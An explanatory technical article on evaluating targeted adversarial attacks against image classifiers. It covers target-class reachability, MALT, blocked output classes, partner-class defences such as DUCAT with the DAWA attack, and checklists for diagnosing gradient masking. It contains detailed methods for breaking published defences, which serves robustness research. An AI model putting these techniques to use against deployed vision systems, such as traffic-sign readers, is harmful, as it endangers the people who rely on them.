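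The two studies' overall success rates differed even more than their order of the targets. Averaged over all 90 pairs, Wei's attacks succeeded about 26% of the time, compared with 97% in Papernot's study. Some of that gap may come from the search. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the source class starts with a logit of 788 and the target with −507. This difference is so large that the gradients of the confidences round to zero, as they did with defensive distillation. Wei and colleagues treat attacking the confidences and attacking the logits as equivalent, but they aren't at this scale.

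A 1 can become a 0 on the network, but the attacks tried rarely achieve it. An iterative attack using the sign of the gradient failed on all 1,135 test images of a 1, while JSMA succeeded on 0.1% of them, or about one image.

### Road and bicycle

Transfer attacks also succeed far more often for some targets than for others. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) built one perturbation for each target and added it to every image. They built the perturbations using CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, without querying the models they attacked. By default, the perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32/255. The table gives the success rates for five targets on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. ResNet and VGG are convolutional networks, and ViT and Swin are transformers.

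| Target class | ResNet | VGG | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 80.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 87.1% | 90.2% | 92.5% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 75.8% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Road | 14.6% | 26.5% | 93.1% | 87.1% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that networks recognise some classes by robust features, such as colours or broad, smooth patterns, which a perturbation can't easily imitate. If this explanation is right, it applies to particular combinations of class and network. Roads, with their large areas of even grey, might be such a class for some networks, but ViT labelled 93.1% of the altered images "road", so the perturbation must have contained enough of whatever ViT uses to recognise roads.

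The surrogate may also contribute, because the CLIP model they used is itself a vision transformer and may share features with ViT and Swin. Shared features can't fully explain the results either, since the bicycle perturbation transferred to the ResNets almost as well as to the transformers. A low success rate in this experiment is weak evidence that "road" is unreachable, because the same perturbation had to work on every image. An attack that adapted the perturbation to one photograph using the ResNet's own gradients might have succeeded.

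### Easiest, average and hardest target

When targets differ this much, a single success rate depends heavily on how the evaluator picks them. Carlini and Wagner's three cases make the choice explicit. Let $r_t(x)$ be the size of the smallest change with which the attack turns image $x$ into class $t$. For an image with source class $y$ and $C$ possible classes, the three cases are

$$\text{best} = \min_{t \neq y} r_t(x), \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{t \neq y} r_t(x), \qquad \text{worst} = \max_{t \neq y} r_t(x)$$

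"Best" and "worst" mean best and worst for the attacker. Choosing a random target for each image estimates the average. With a fixed limit on the change to the image, best-case success means reaching at least one wrong class, and worst-case success means reaching every wrong class.

An evaluator could report very different success rates for the same attack on the same network, depending on whether they use the best case, the average or the worst case over target classes. In Wei's study, the attack reached 8 on 97.0% of the images of a 1, so the best-case rate for these images is at least 97.0%. It reached 0 on only 0.1% of them, so the worst-case rate is at most 0.1%. The average over the nine targets is 53.4%.

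The best case matters if any mistake would do harm, and the worst case matters if the question is whether an attacker can get any label they choose. Neither is much help to someone concerned with one particular confusion, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit sign, who needs the success rate for that pair.

### How far away is a class?

A low logit seems to make a class hard to reach, but the logit is only half of the calculation. It also matters how quickly the logit rises when the pixels change. Let $g = z_y(x) - z_t(x)$ be the gap between the source and target logits, and let $w = \nabla z_t(x) - \nabla z_y(x)$ be the difference between their gradients. If the network were linear near the image, a change δ would give

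$$z_t(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta) = -g + \sum_j w_j \delta_j$$

When no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker gains most by moving each one by the full ε in the direction of the sign of $w_j$. This closes the gap by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, so the target draws level with the source class at

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{g}{\lVert w \rVert_1}, \qquad \lVert w \rVert_1 = \sum_j |w_j|$$

The sum in the denominator is the dual norm for this kind of limit, meaning the most the difference in logits can rise per unit of allowed change. If the attack instead limits the Euclidean size of the change, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $w$.

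Consider two possible targets at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Target | Logit gap | Norm of gradient difference | Distance | In colour levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 3 | 50 | 0.060 | 15.3 |
| Class B | 6 | 200 | 0.030 | 7.7 |

Class A has about 20 times the confidence of class B, since $e^3 \approx 20$, but it is nearly twice as far away as the limit allows, while class B is just within the limit. An attacker who tried only the class with the higher logit would pick A, fail, and perhaps conclude that the image was robust.

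The estimate puts B only just within reach. If the norm fell from 200 to below about 191 as the image changed, B would be out of reach too. Real networks are not linear, so the estimated distance cannot prove that a target is reachable or unreachable. But if an attack misses a target whose estimated distance was a tenth of ε, search failure is a reasonable first suspicion.

### Choosing targets with MALT

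MALT uses this idea to choose which classes to target. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT instead takes the top 100, divides each one's logit gap by the norm of its gradient difference, and targets the nine with the smallest ratios. Melamed and colleagues describe the gap as the distance to cover and the norm as the speed. They prove that, for a linear classifier, the class with the smallest ratio needs the smallest Euclidean change to reach.

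MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on a few more, in tests on four robust CIFAR-100 models at ε = 8/255 and five robust ImageNet models at 4/255. In two of the ImageNet examples, the classes MALT reached ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, well outside the nine top-ranked classes that AutoAttack targets.

MALT caused mistakes on only a few additional images. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by a further 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, or one to three images out of 5,000. On CIFAR-100, the improvement ranged from zero to 0.07 points, or seven images out of 10,000. For CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues also compared the best of five MALT runs with AutoAttack results from a public leaderboard, though they counted only extra successes on targets outside the top nine. For these models, the highest-scoring classes were therefore nearly always good enough targets for causing some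 mistake, and MALT's main practical benefit is that it saves computation.

MALT's success also depended on which attack followed its ranking of target classes. On one ImageNet model, MALT reduced accuracy to 59.84% with Auto-PGD but only to 60.64% with FAB, a weaker result than AutoAttack's 59.90%. Considering all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 did not change the Auto-PGD result on that model.

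The proof measures change by Euclidean distance, while the tests limit the change to each pixel, and these two measures can rank target classes differently. Suppose two targets have the same logit gap. For the first, the gradient difference is 1 at 100 pixel values and zero elsewhere, so its Euclidean norm is 10 and its absolute sum is 100. For the second, it is 0.05 at 10,000 values and zero elsewhere, so the norm is 5 and the sum is 500. The first target is twice as close by Euclidean distance, but the second is five times as close when the change to each pixel is limited. In principle, the absolute sum would fit the tests better than the Euclidean norm, though Melamed and colleagues report no comparison of the two.

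The estimate also relies on the gradient staying roughly the same between the original image and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues measured this on two robust models and found that the gradient changed very little along random directions and more along the attack direction. They also proved a version of the claim, but only for two-layer networks under strong assumptions about the data. On one image that AutoAttack had failed to attack, the logits followed a visibly less linear path than usual. They suspect that hard-to-attack images tend to behave this way. If so, the ranking would be least reliable for the images where a good choice of target matters most.

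### Trying every class instead

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack changes its target at each restart and needs no ranking of the classes. On CIFAR-10, MALT's selection would affect only the order in which it attacks the classes, because it would attack all nine wrong classes anyway.

In the toy classifier from the first section, both wrong classes start one logit behind the correct one, so confidence doesn't favor either as a target. The gradient differences are 0.5 for class 1 and 1.5 for class 2, so class 1 is at a distance of 2 and class 2 is at 0.67. Only class 2 is within the limit of 1. MALT's ratio would rank class 2 first, while MultiTargeted would find it by trying both.

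With 1,000 classes, attacking every wrong class for 100 steps takes about a hundred times as many gradients as computing MALT's ratio for all of them. But a class that MALT ranks tenth is never attacked, and a bad linear estimate can rank a reachable class that low. A sensible compromise is to attack every class once on a small sample of images and check whether the successful targets ranked near the top. If they did, the ranking is probably good enough for the rest of the test.

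Both methods look for the attacker's best case. If the evaluator fixes one target class in advance, there is no target to choose, so the whole budget should go to that class.

### When similar classes compete

The distance $\varepsilon_t$ compares the target only with the source class, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the target scores higher than every other class. In a linear model, this makes no difference for the nearest class, because no other class can outscore the source with a smaller change. For classes further away, another class may outscore the source before the target does.

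Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a ship "Labrador retriever". The Labrador's logit is 6 below the ship's, and the norm of their gradient difference is 200, so the distance is 6/200 = 0.030. The Labrador can therefore overtake the ship at ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031. But the golden retriever's logit is 1 above the Labrador's, and the norm of the gradient difference between the two retrievers is only 20 because both classes respond to almost the same patterns. Catching up with the golden retriever takes at least 1/20 = 0.050, which is more than ε allows, so the attack can change the label to a dog but not specifically to a Labrador.

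In a linear model, an attack can reach a target class only if, for each other class, some perturbation of size at most ε would raise the target's score above that class's score. Even then the target may be unreachable, because a perturbation that raises its score relative to one class can lower it relative to another. MALT compares each target only with the source class, which suits its purpose because any misclassification lowers the model's accuracy. But this comparison is too optimistic for predicting whether an attack can reach a particular target, since a third class may still score higher.

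This kind of competition seems to have affected the perturbations of Xu and colleagues on ImageNet. Averaged over seven families of models, "Labrador retriever" was the top prediction on 23.0% of the altered images but among the top five on 63.4%. For "hen", the figures were 69.7% and 95.5%. When "Labrador retriever" was in the top five, it ranked first about 36% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% for "hen" and three other targets. The Labrador's lower top-five rate could mean that the class was harder to approach in general, but it could also come from competition, since ImageNet has more than enough dog breeds to fill the top five.

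### Images that only a network recognises

An older experiment that didn't start from a photograph found a similar gap for dogs and cats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that look meaningless to people but a network assigns to a class with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps the best image found so far for each class, randomly changes one, and saves the result for any class where it beats the current best. An image evolving toward one class can therefore become the best image for another.

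On an ImageNet network, the first version changed pixels independently, so its images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although it found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The second version evolved small programs that compute each pixel's colour from its position, so its images had symmetries and repeated patterns. It reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

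Both versions attacked the same classes on the same kind of network, so much of the difficulty in the first version must have come from the search. Changing pixels one at a time at random seldom produces a pattern that helps, while a program that draws stripes or repeated shapes can produce one with a single change. Someone who had seen only the first result might have thought that most of the classes resisted such images. (On ImageNet, even 21.59% may be enough to win the label.)

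Even with patterned images, about 130 dog and cat classes got lower confidence than the others. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. First, ImageNet contains so many pictures of dogs and cats that the network may use more of its units for them and overfit less, which would make these classes harder to imitate. Second, the softmax gives a breed high confidence only if the image scores high for that breed and low for all related ones. A picture with features of a Japanese spaniel may raise the score for the Blenheim spaniel just as much. Consistent with this, the evolved images for related classes often looked alike, and one type of image got high confidence for three kinds of small, fluffy dogs.

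The logits could help separate the two explanations. If the target's logit rises as high as other classes' logits do when they are the target, but the logits of similar breeds rise with it, competition is the problem. If the target's logit stays low, the network is probably harder to fool about that class. The confidences that Nguyen and colleagues report for each class can't distinguish these cases. The same check is useful in ordinary targeted attacks and takes no extra computation there.

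Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the target's confidence, and they report producing unrecognisable images that the classifier labels with 99.99% confidence. But their medians over all 1,000 classes come from evolutionary search, so we can't assume from them that gradient ascent would succeed on every class.

None of these images had to stay within ε of a photograph. They show that the network can output a class, but the nearest image it assigns to that class may be far outside the perturbation set around a given photograph.

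## When the output layer blocks a class or captures the search

In rare cases, no image can make the network predict the target class, because the last layer never gives that class the highest score. Other networks have extra output classes that draw an attack away from a real mistake. Running the attack for more steps doesn't help in either case.

### A class that can't win

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers $h$, called features, and the last layer computes the logit for each class $i$ as $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ holds the weights for that class and the bias $b_i$ is a constant.

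Take a network with a single feature $h$, no biases, and three classes with weights −1, 0 and 1. The logits are then $-h$, 0 and $h$. The middle class never strictly wins, because either $h$ or $-h$ is always at least 0. It can only tie, which happens when $h = 0$ and all three logits are equal.

An attack targeting the middle class would still appear to make progress. The target margin is $-|h|$, so as the attack moves $h$ toward zero, the margin rises toward zero and the target's confidence rises toward one third. A run that ends this close to success is normally worth extending, but no extension would succeed here.

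If the middle class has a positive bias $b$, it wins whenever $|h| < b$. If $b$ is negative, its target margin never rises above $b$, so it can never win. A mask that switches a label off works like an enormous negative bias. A large positive bias can block the other two classes. With $b = 5$, they need $|h|$ above 5, so if the earlier layers only produce values of $h$ between −3 and 3, the network always predicts the middle class.

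### The general condition and an exact test

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call a class "unargmaxable" if no features can give it the highest logit. For layers without biases, they start from an earlier result by David Demeter and colleagues: a class can't win if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. To see why, write $w_t = \sum_{i \neq t} \lambda_i w_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Multiplying by $h$ gives

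$$z_t = \sum_{i \neq t} \lambda_i z_i$$

and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In the example, the middle weight is the average of the other two, since $0 = \tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(1)$. With biases, the class is blocked if the same $\lambda_i$ also satisfy $b_t \le \sum \lambda_i b_i$, which is why any positive $b$ frees the middle class.

To test a real layer, Grivas and colleagues look for features that would let class $t$ win. It wins when

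$$(w_i - w_t) \cdot h + (b_i - b_t) < 0 \quad \text{for every } i \neq t$$

Each inequality cuts away half of the feature space, and the question is whether anything remains. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, gives an exact answer. The program looks for the largest ball that fits into the remaining region, with centre $h$ and radius $r$:

$$\max_{h,\,r} \; r \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_i - w_t) \cdot h + r\,\lVert w_i - w_t \rVert_2 \le b_t - b_i, \qquad -100 \le h_j \le 100$$

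If the largest $r$ is positive, the classifier assigns class $t$ to the features at the centre of the ball. Otherwise, no such features exist within the allowed range. In the three-class example, the constraints for the middle class are $-h + r \le b$ and $h + r \le b$. The largest radius is $b$, at $h = 0$, so the classifier can predict the middle class only if $b$ is positive.

The exact test was slow for layers with more than 1,000 classes, so Grivas and colleagues first ran a quicker search, with up to 2,500 steps per class, and used the exact test where the search failed. They checked 150 public models that output tokens (words or pieces of words). None of the 7 language models had a blocked token, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. Most of the blocked tokens were rare fragments, and Grivas and colleagues expect them to have little effect on the translations.

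A failure of the quicker search is weak evidence that the output layer can't produce a token. On one English-to-German model from Facebook, the search failed for 184 tokens, but the exact test showed that the output layer could produce all of them.

### Can this happen in an image classifier?

The models in that study used at most 1,024 features to choose tokens from vocabularies that typically contain tens of thousands. Image classifiers usually have far fewer classes. If the features can take any values and there are at least $C - 1$ of them, the layer can rank the $C$ classes in any order, so no class is blocked. The exceptions are layers whose weights are related in a special way, such as when one class's weights are exactly the average of two others'.

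A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features and 10 classes, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so both have more features than classes. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet has only 512 features for 1,000 classes, but this doesn't necessarily block any class. With random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect no blocked class among 10,000 once there are more than about 30 features.

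However, the features of many image classifiers can't take every value. ResNets, for instance, replace negative numbers with zero shortly before the last layer, so their features are never negative. Suppose there are two features and two classes without biases. Class A has weights 2 and 3, and class B has weights 1 and 1. If both features could be −1, class B would win because it would score −2 and class A would score −5. With non-negative features, class B never scores higher than class A. Having as many features as classes therefore doesn't guarantee that every class can win. In the three-class example, a non-negative $h$ blocks the class with weight −1 as well as the middle one.

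The exact test covers this case if the evaluator adds the constraint $h_j \ge 0$ for every feature. Class $t$ is then blocked whenever some weighted average of the other classes has weights at least as large as those in $w_t$ on every feature and a bias at least as large as $b_t$. This condition is easier to satisfy than the earlier one, which required the averaged weights to equal $w_t$ exactly.

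A network trained on enough pictures of every class is unlikely to have a blocked class, because training penalises low scores for the correct class. If the test finds a blocked class, and the constraints cover every feature vector the network can produce, no image will receive that label at any ε. If the test finds that a class is not blocked, this shows only that suitable features exist. The earlier layers may be unable to produce them from any image, let alone from one within ε of a given photograph.

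### Partner classes that catch the attack

In a newer kind of defence, the output layer can produce every class but also has extra classes, where attacks tend to end up. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, found that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images fooled networks trained with several different methods. They concluded that requiring a network to give a clean image and its attacked version the same label is too strict. Their method, DUCAT, adds a "dummy" partner for each of the $C$ real classes. If the network predicts partner $k + C$, a rule outside the network changes the answer to class $k$.

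During DUCAT training, a clean image's label puts 75% of its weight on the true class and 25% on that class's partner, while an attacked image's label puts all of its weight on the partner. On CIFAR-10, adding DUCAT to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Gains on both are unusual because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on clean images.

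An ordinary untargeted attack counts as successful when

$$z_y < \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

but a DUCAT classifier gives a wrong answer only when

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+C}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\; y+C\}} z_i$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat has logits of 4 for "cat", 2.9 for its partner and −2 for "dog", the strongest other class. An attack changes them to 2, 6 and −1. The attack has succeeded by the first condition, since the partner now leads "cat" by 4. But the classifier still outputs "cat", and the gap the attack must close to cause a real mistake has grown from 6 to 7.

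The training labels make this outcome likely. On a clean image that the network fits perfectly, the true class has 75% confidence and the partner has 25%, so the partner's logit is only $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ lower and every other class is negligible. Untargeted cross-entropy weights each rival by its confidence, so nearly all of its gradient goes into raising the partner. Once the partner leads, the loss can keep improving as the image moves further into the partner class, so extra steps may only make things worse.

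### The attack that avoids the partner

In March 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, published an attack that lowers the true class and its partner together. Write $\ell(k)$ for the cross-entropy with label $k$. DAWA raises

$$\alpha\,\ell(y) + (1 - \alpha)\,\ell(y + C), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+C})}}$$

where the constant $c$ sets how sharply the attack favours whichever of the two is ahead. It also rescales the logits as in Yu's earlier MIFPE loss. Without that rescaling and with $c = 1$, the gradient is exactly that of $-\log(p_y + p_{y+C})$, the cross-entropy of a classifier that adds up the confidences of each pair. The central idea is therefore simple: attack the label that the user sees.

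The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 for three kinds of adversarial training. MART gives special treatment to images the network already misclassifies, and consistency training encourages similar predictions for different attacked versions of an image. The first column of results comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Training | AutoAttack, no partners | AutoAttack, with partners | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
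|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

The 1,000-step version, which combines untargeted and targeted runs, lowers the first network's accuracy to about half of what it was under AutoAttack. It also leaves all three networks less accurate than networks trained the same way without partner classes. The partner classes therefore seem to have made these networks easier to fool, though the accuracies being compared come from two different attacks.

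The iteration budget had little to do with these failures. On the first network, three steps of DAWA did better than all 4,900 steps of AutoAttack. Attacks with the wrong objective failed even when they used losses that had worked well on other defences. An attack with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss left accuracy at 73.03%, compared with 62.71% for PGD. The margin loss depends only on the strongest rival class, which on this network is usually the partner, whereas PGD's cross-entropy loss gives some weight to the other classes.

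The paper's opening figure gives accuracies that match no row of the results table, although its caption describes the same defence: 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under DAWA with 100 steps and 26.42% with 1,000. Yu and colleagues describe no separate setting that would explain the difference. A larger network doesn't explain it either, since Wang and colleagues report 58.77% under AutoAttack for theirs. The table's figures for clean images, PGD and AutoAttack are identical to the three-run averages that Wang and colleagues had published, so Yu's team may have copied them instead of measuring them again. The opening figure's numbers could then come from a single trained network, but this is a guess. In both the figure and the table, DAWA lowers accuracy by about 30 points more than AutoAttack.

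### Why random targets missed it

Wang and colleagues tested whether a targeted attack could get around the partners. When they ran 10 steps of PGD toward a randomly chosen real class, the network kept 70.23% accuracy, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted attack. They took this as evidence that targeted attacks were not a serious threat to DUCAT. But a random target is usually harder to reach than the easiest one, and 10 steps is a short run.

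In their results, the random-target attack lowered accuracy more with partner classes (from 88.81% to 70.23%, a loss of 18.6 points) than without them (from 82.92% to 73.02%, a loss of 9.9 points).

Wang and colleagues also assume that an attacker knows the network but not which partner belongs to which class, because the rule that pairs them runs outside the network. This protection is weak because training assigns a quarter of each clean image's label to the partner class. An attacker should usually be able to find the pairing by running a few ordinary photographs through the network and checking which class scores second-highest.

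For someone who fixes the target in advance, partner classes can also cause the opposite error. If an attack aimed at class $t$ ends in partner $t + C$, the classifier answers $t$, so the attack has succeeded. The ordinary target margin is negative and records a failure. The correct margin for such a classifier is

$$\max(z_t,\, z_{t+C}) - \max_{i \notin \{t,\; t+C\}} z_i$$

### Rejection classes

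Some classifiers have one extra class, $r$, for inputs that they should refuse to label. It can trap an untargeted attack in the same way as a partner class. If the attack only tries to move the image away from the source class, and $r$ is the easiest class to reach, the image ends up there and the system refuses to answer. To make the system give a wrong answer, the attack needs

$$\max(z_y,\, z_r) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\; r\}} z_i$$

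and its loss has to push down both $z_y$ and $z_r$. Another option is to aim at each wrong class in turn.

However, a refusal isn't a correct answer, unlike a prediction that the system maps back to the true label. A car's camera system that refuses to label a stop sign may be as dangerous as one that misreads it. The evaluator should therefore report refusals separately from wrong answers.

In a targeted attack, the target margin has to be measured against the rejection class as well as the real classes. Suppose the target has a logit of 4, the source class 3 and the rejection class 6. Code that compares only the real classes would record a success with a margin of 1, but the true margin is −2 and the system rejects the input. A loss with the same omission has no term that lowers the rejection logit, so the search can stay in the rejection region until the budget runs out.

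### Two quick checks

Before trying more attack steps on a failed target, the evaluator can run ordinary photographs of the target class through the complete system. If none of them is given the target label, the cause may be a mask, a blocked class, or a mismatch between the attack's class numbering and the model's. The linear program can determine whether the output layer is the cause.

Evaluators can also check an attack by running the final images from a sample of its successes and failures through the system exactly as users would, with any mapping or rejection rule switched on. For every image, the system's output should agree with the attack's record of success or failure. If the system returns the source label or a refusal for an image recorded as a success, the attack has been optimizing for the wrong goal, and the evaluator should correct both the success test and the loss before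 running it again.

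## Diagnosing a failed run step by step

If a system labels ordinary photographs of the target class correctly, it can output that class. A failed run then means either that no perturbation within this ε produces the class or that something went wrong in the attack. Faults in the attack are much easier to check. For six of them, Pintor and colleagues define an indicator that a program can compute as on or off for each image. They compute two before the attack, three after it, and the one that needs the most computation last, on a small sample. Someone who already has a failed run can start with its log, which takes no extra computation.

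| Check | Extra computation | What to do if it finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded success | None, if the run logged its logits | Count the success and correct the code |
| Unavailable gradient | One gradient | Change the loss or approximate the faulty layer |
| Unstable loss | 101 forward passes | Average the gradient over several draws |
| Incomplete optimisation | None | Run longer or take larger steps |
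| Transfer failure | One forward pass | Include the whole system in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | A long run on each of about ten images | Change the loss or the starting point |
| Positive control | About 1,000 forward passes and one run per image | Strengthen the attack before relying on its failures |
| Gradient-free attack | Thousands of forward passes or more | Look for masked gradients |

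The check for incomplete optimisation comes fourth, even though it needs no extra computation, because a search with a useless gradient can appear to have converged. Pintor and colleagues do not trust their own convergence figures for models with an unstable loss.

### Look for a success in the log

If the target margin was positive at any step, the class is reachable and no further diagnosis is needed. Pintor and colleagues' indicator is on when the returned image fails but an earlier one succeeded. They found this on 23% of images when they repeated the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. AutoAttack has a related fault in that it returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example, which makes it misleading for testing transfer to another model.

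A log can also contain false successes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected an earlier version of their results because their attack had made changes ten times larger than ε allowed. Each stage of the attack had measured ε from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Their corrected attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the full defence. This check takes one forward pass per image, so there is little reason to skip it.

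Errors like these are a good reason to use an attack implementation that other people have tested. Many evaluations rely on unverified code and unequal budgets, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions.

### Is there a usable gradient?

The indicator for unavailable gradients is on if every entry of the loss gradient is zero or if computing the gradient returns an error. Pintor and colleagues check this at the original image. It makes sense to check again at the last image of the run, since an attack can start normally and stall later in a flat region.

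Zero gradients still occur in recent work. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), networks trained on ballot images often gave two confidences of exactly 1 and 0 because of rounding, as in defensive distillation. A modified DLR loss got around this. On a third network, Auto-PGD's success rate did not rise steadily with ε. That is another warning sign, because the larger perturbation set contains every image in the smaller one, so a better search could never do worse at the larger ε.

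A gradient can also be nonzero and still useless. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues measure how much the loss changes when the image barely changes. They draw $s$ random images very close to $x$ and compute

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{s} \left| \frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0} \right|,\; 1\right)$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at $x$ and $L_i$ the loss at the $i$-th neighbour. They use $s = 100$ neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 and switch the indicator on when $V$ is at least 10%. For example, if the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs by 0.5 on average among its neighbours, $V$ is 25%. The defences with noisy gradients averaged 41% and 100%, while the other models stayed at about 3% or less, so the exact threshold matters little.

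$V$ divides by the loss at the image, so it becomes very sensitive when that loss is near zero. A targeted run with the logit loss that ends at a margin of −0.01 would have a $V$ of 20% if the loss at its neighbours differed by only 0.002. Measuring $V$ at the start of such a run, or with a different loss, is safer. Pintor and colleagues' pseudo-code also draws neighbours differently from their text, changing each pixel value by up to 0.0005. On a CIFAR-10 image, this gives a typical distance of about 0.016, 16 times the stated radius. Anyone who reports $V$ should therefore say how they drew the neighbours.

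If the model is random, its loss changes even when the image stays the same, and older checks can miss this. The five signs of gradient masking that Athalye's team listed are:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one,
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access,
- an attack with no limit on ε does not always succeed,
- random sampling finds adversarial examples, and
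- a larger ε does not increase success.

Popovic and colleagues tested a defence that shows none of these warning signs. It adds random noise to a network's weights. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained network kept 50.9% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network easier to fool. Evaluators should therefore average the gradient for any randomised model, even when no warning sign appears.

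### Did the search finish?

The indicator for incomplete optimisation uses the quantity $D$ from the section on stopping too early, with the same 1% threshold. If the indicator is on, the evaluator should run the attack longer. Doubling the number of steps is a good check even if the indicator is off.

This indicator was on for every image in the original evaluation of ensemble diversity, a defence made of several networks trained to behave differently. That evaluation used only 10 steps, so with $k = 10$ the last ten steps are the whole run, and $D$ is 100% for any image on which the loss improved at all. The result is correct here, but it only confirms that the run was short. (Pintor and colleagues name the transfer indicator for this defence in their text, but mark incomplete optimisation in their table, which fits their explanation.) With 100 steps, the defence's accuracy fell from 48%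 to 0%.

A smooth loss curve is a sign that the search is working, but it doesn't show how robust the model is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study by one independent researcher, compares two networks adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. One was trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Under attack at ε = 0.2, the first kept 8.4% accuracy and the second 68.2%. Yet their average losses during recorded 20-step attacks were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. The study concludes that loss curves and gradient alignment (how similar the gradient's direction is from one step to the next) look alike for models of very different robustness, but the number of steps before the first error distinguishes them.

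The study's numbers support only part of this conclusion. The recorded attacks used ε = 0.1, where the two networks had nearly the same accuracy, 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar loss curves are unsurprising. Gradient alignment differed a lot at the first step, averaging 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other. In the accuracy test at ε = 0.1, about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly after the attack, so step counts can't have distinguished the two networks much either. The study also covers only untargeted attacks on one small network design. Still, recording when the label first changes takes no extra computation, and for a targeted attack the equivalent is the first step at which the network predicts the target class.

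### Does a success on a stand-in carry over?

Some attacks use a stand-in, a simplified copy of the system without the parts that are hard to differentiate. The transfer-failure indicator is on when the final image fools the stand-in but not the real system. The target class may still be reachable, because the attack optimized the image without the missing parts.

Pintor and colleagues' example is a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its inventors had attacked the network without the compression, and most of the resulting images failed against the full defence. When Pintor's team included the compression in the attack, approximated its gradient, and aimed for high confidence in a wrong class, accuracy fell from 74% to 1%.

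Using a stand-in isn't always a mistake. Zhang and colleagues' attack worked much better when they replaced one part of the defence with a simple average, because that part was masking the gradient. But the evaluator still needs to test the final images on the real system.

### Remove the limit on ε

When the first five checks find nothing, the next step is to run the attack toward the same target with no limit on ε. Every possible image is then allowed, including real photographs of the target class. If the system labels even one of those photographs correctly, an image with the target label exists, so a failure must come from the search.

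The perturbation limit has to be removed completely for a targeted attack. At ε = 0.5, half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same grey square, and Carlini and colleagues point out that no classifier can then do better than guessing. But the classifier gives the grey square only one label, which may not be the target, so guaranteeing that an attack can reach every target requires the full range. The run also needs enough steps. A hundred steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 200 levels, while going from black to white takes 255, so an unconstrained run with the usual settings could fail just because it is too short.

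Pintor and colleagues run this test on ten images and report a fault if the attack fails on any of them. The usual fix is to change the loss, though finding a suitable one takes some manual work. The table shows their results for seven defences, each tested on 100 images. For "Auto-PGD", the first result uses cross-entropy and the second uses the DLR loss.

| Defence | Indicators on in the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, Auto-PGD | Accuracy after fixes |
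|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradient, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99%, 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable loss, discarded success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35%, 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | unstable loss, discarded success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12%, 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0%, 0% | 0% |
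| Detector of adversarial examples | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3%, 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | unavailable gradient, transfer failure | 74% | 51%, 70% | 1% |
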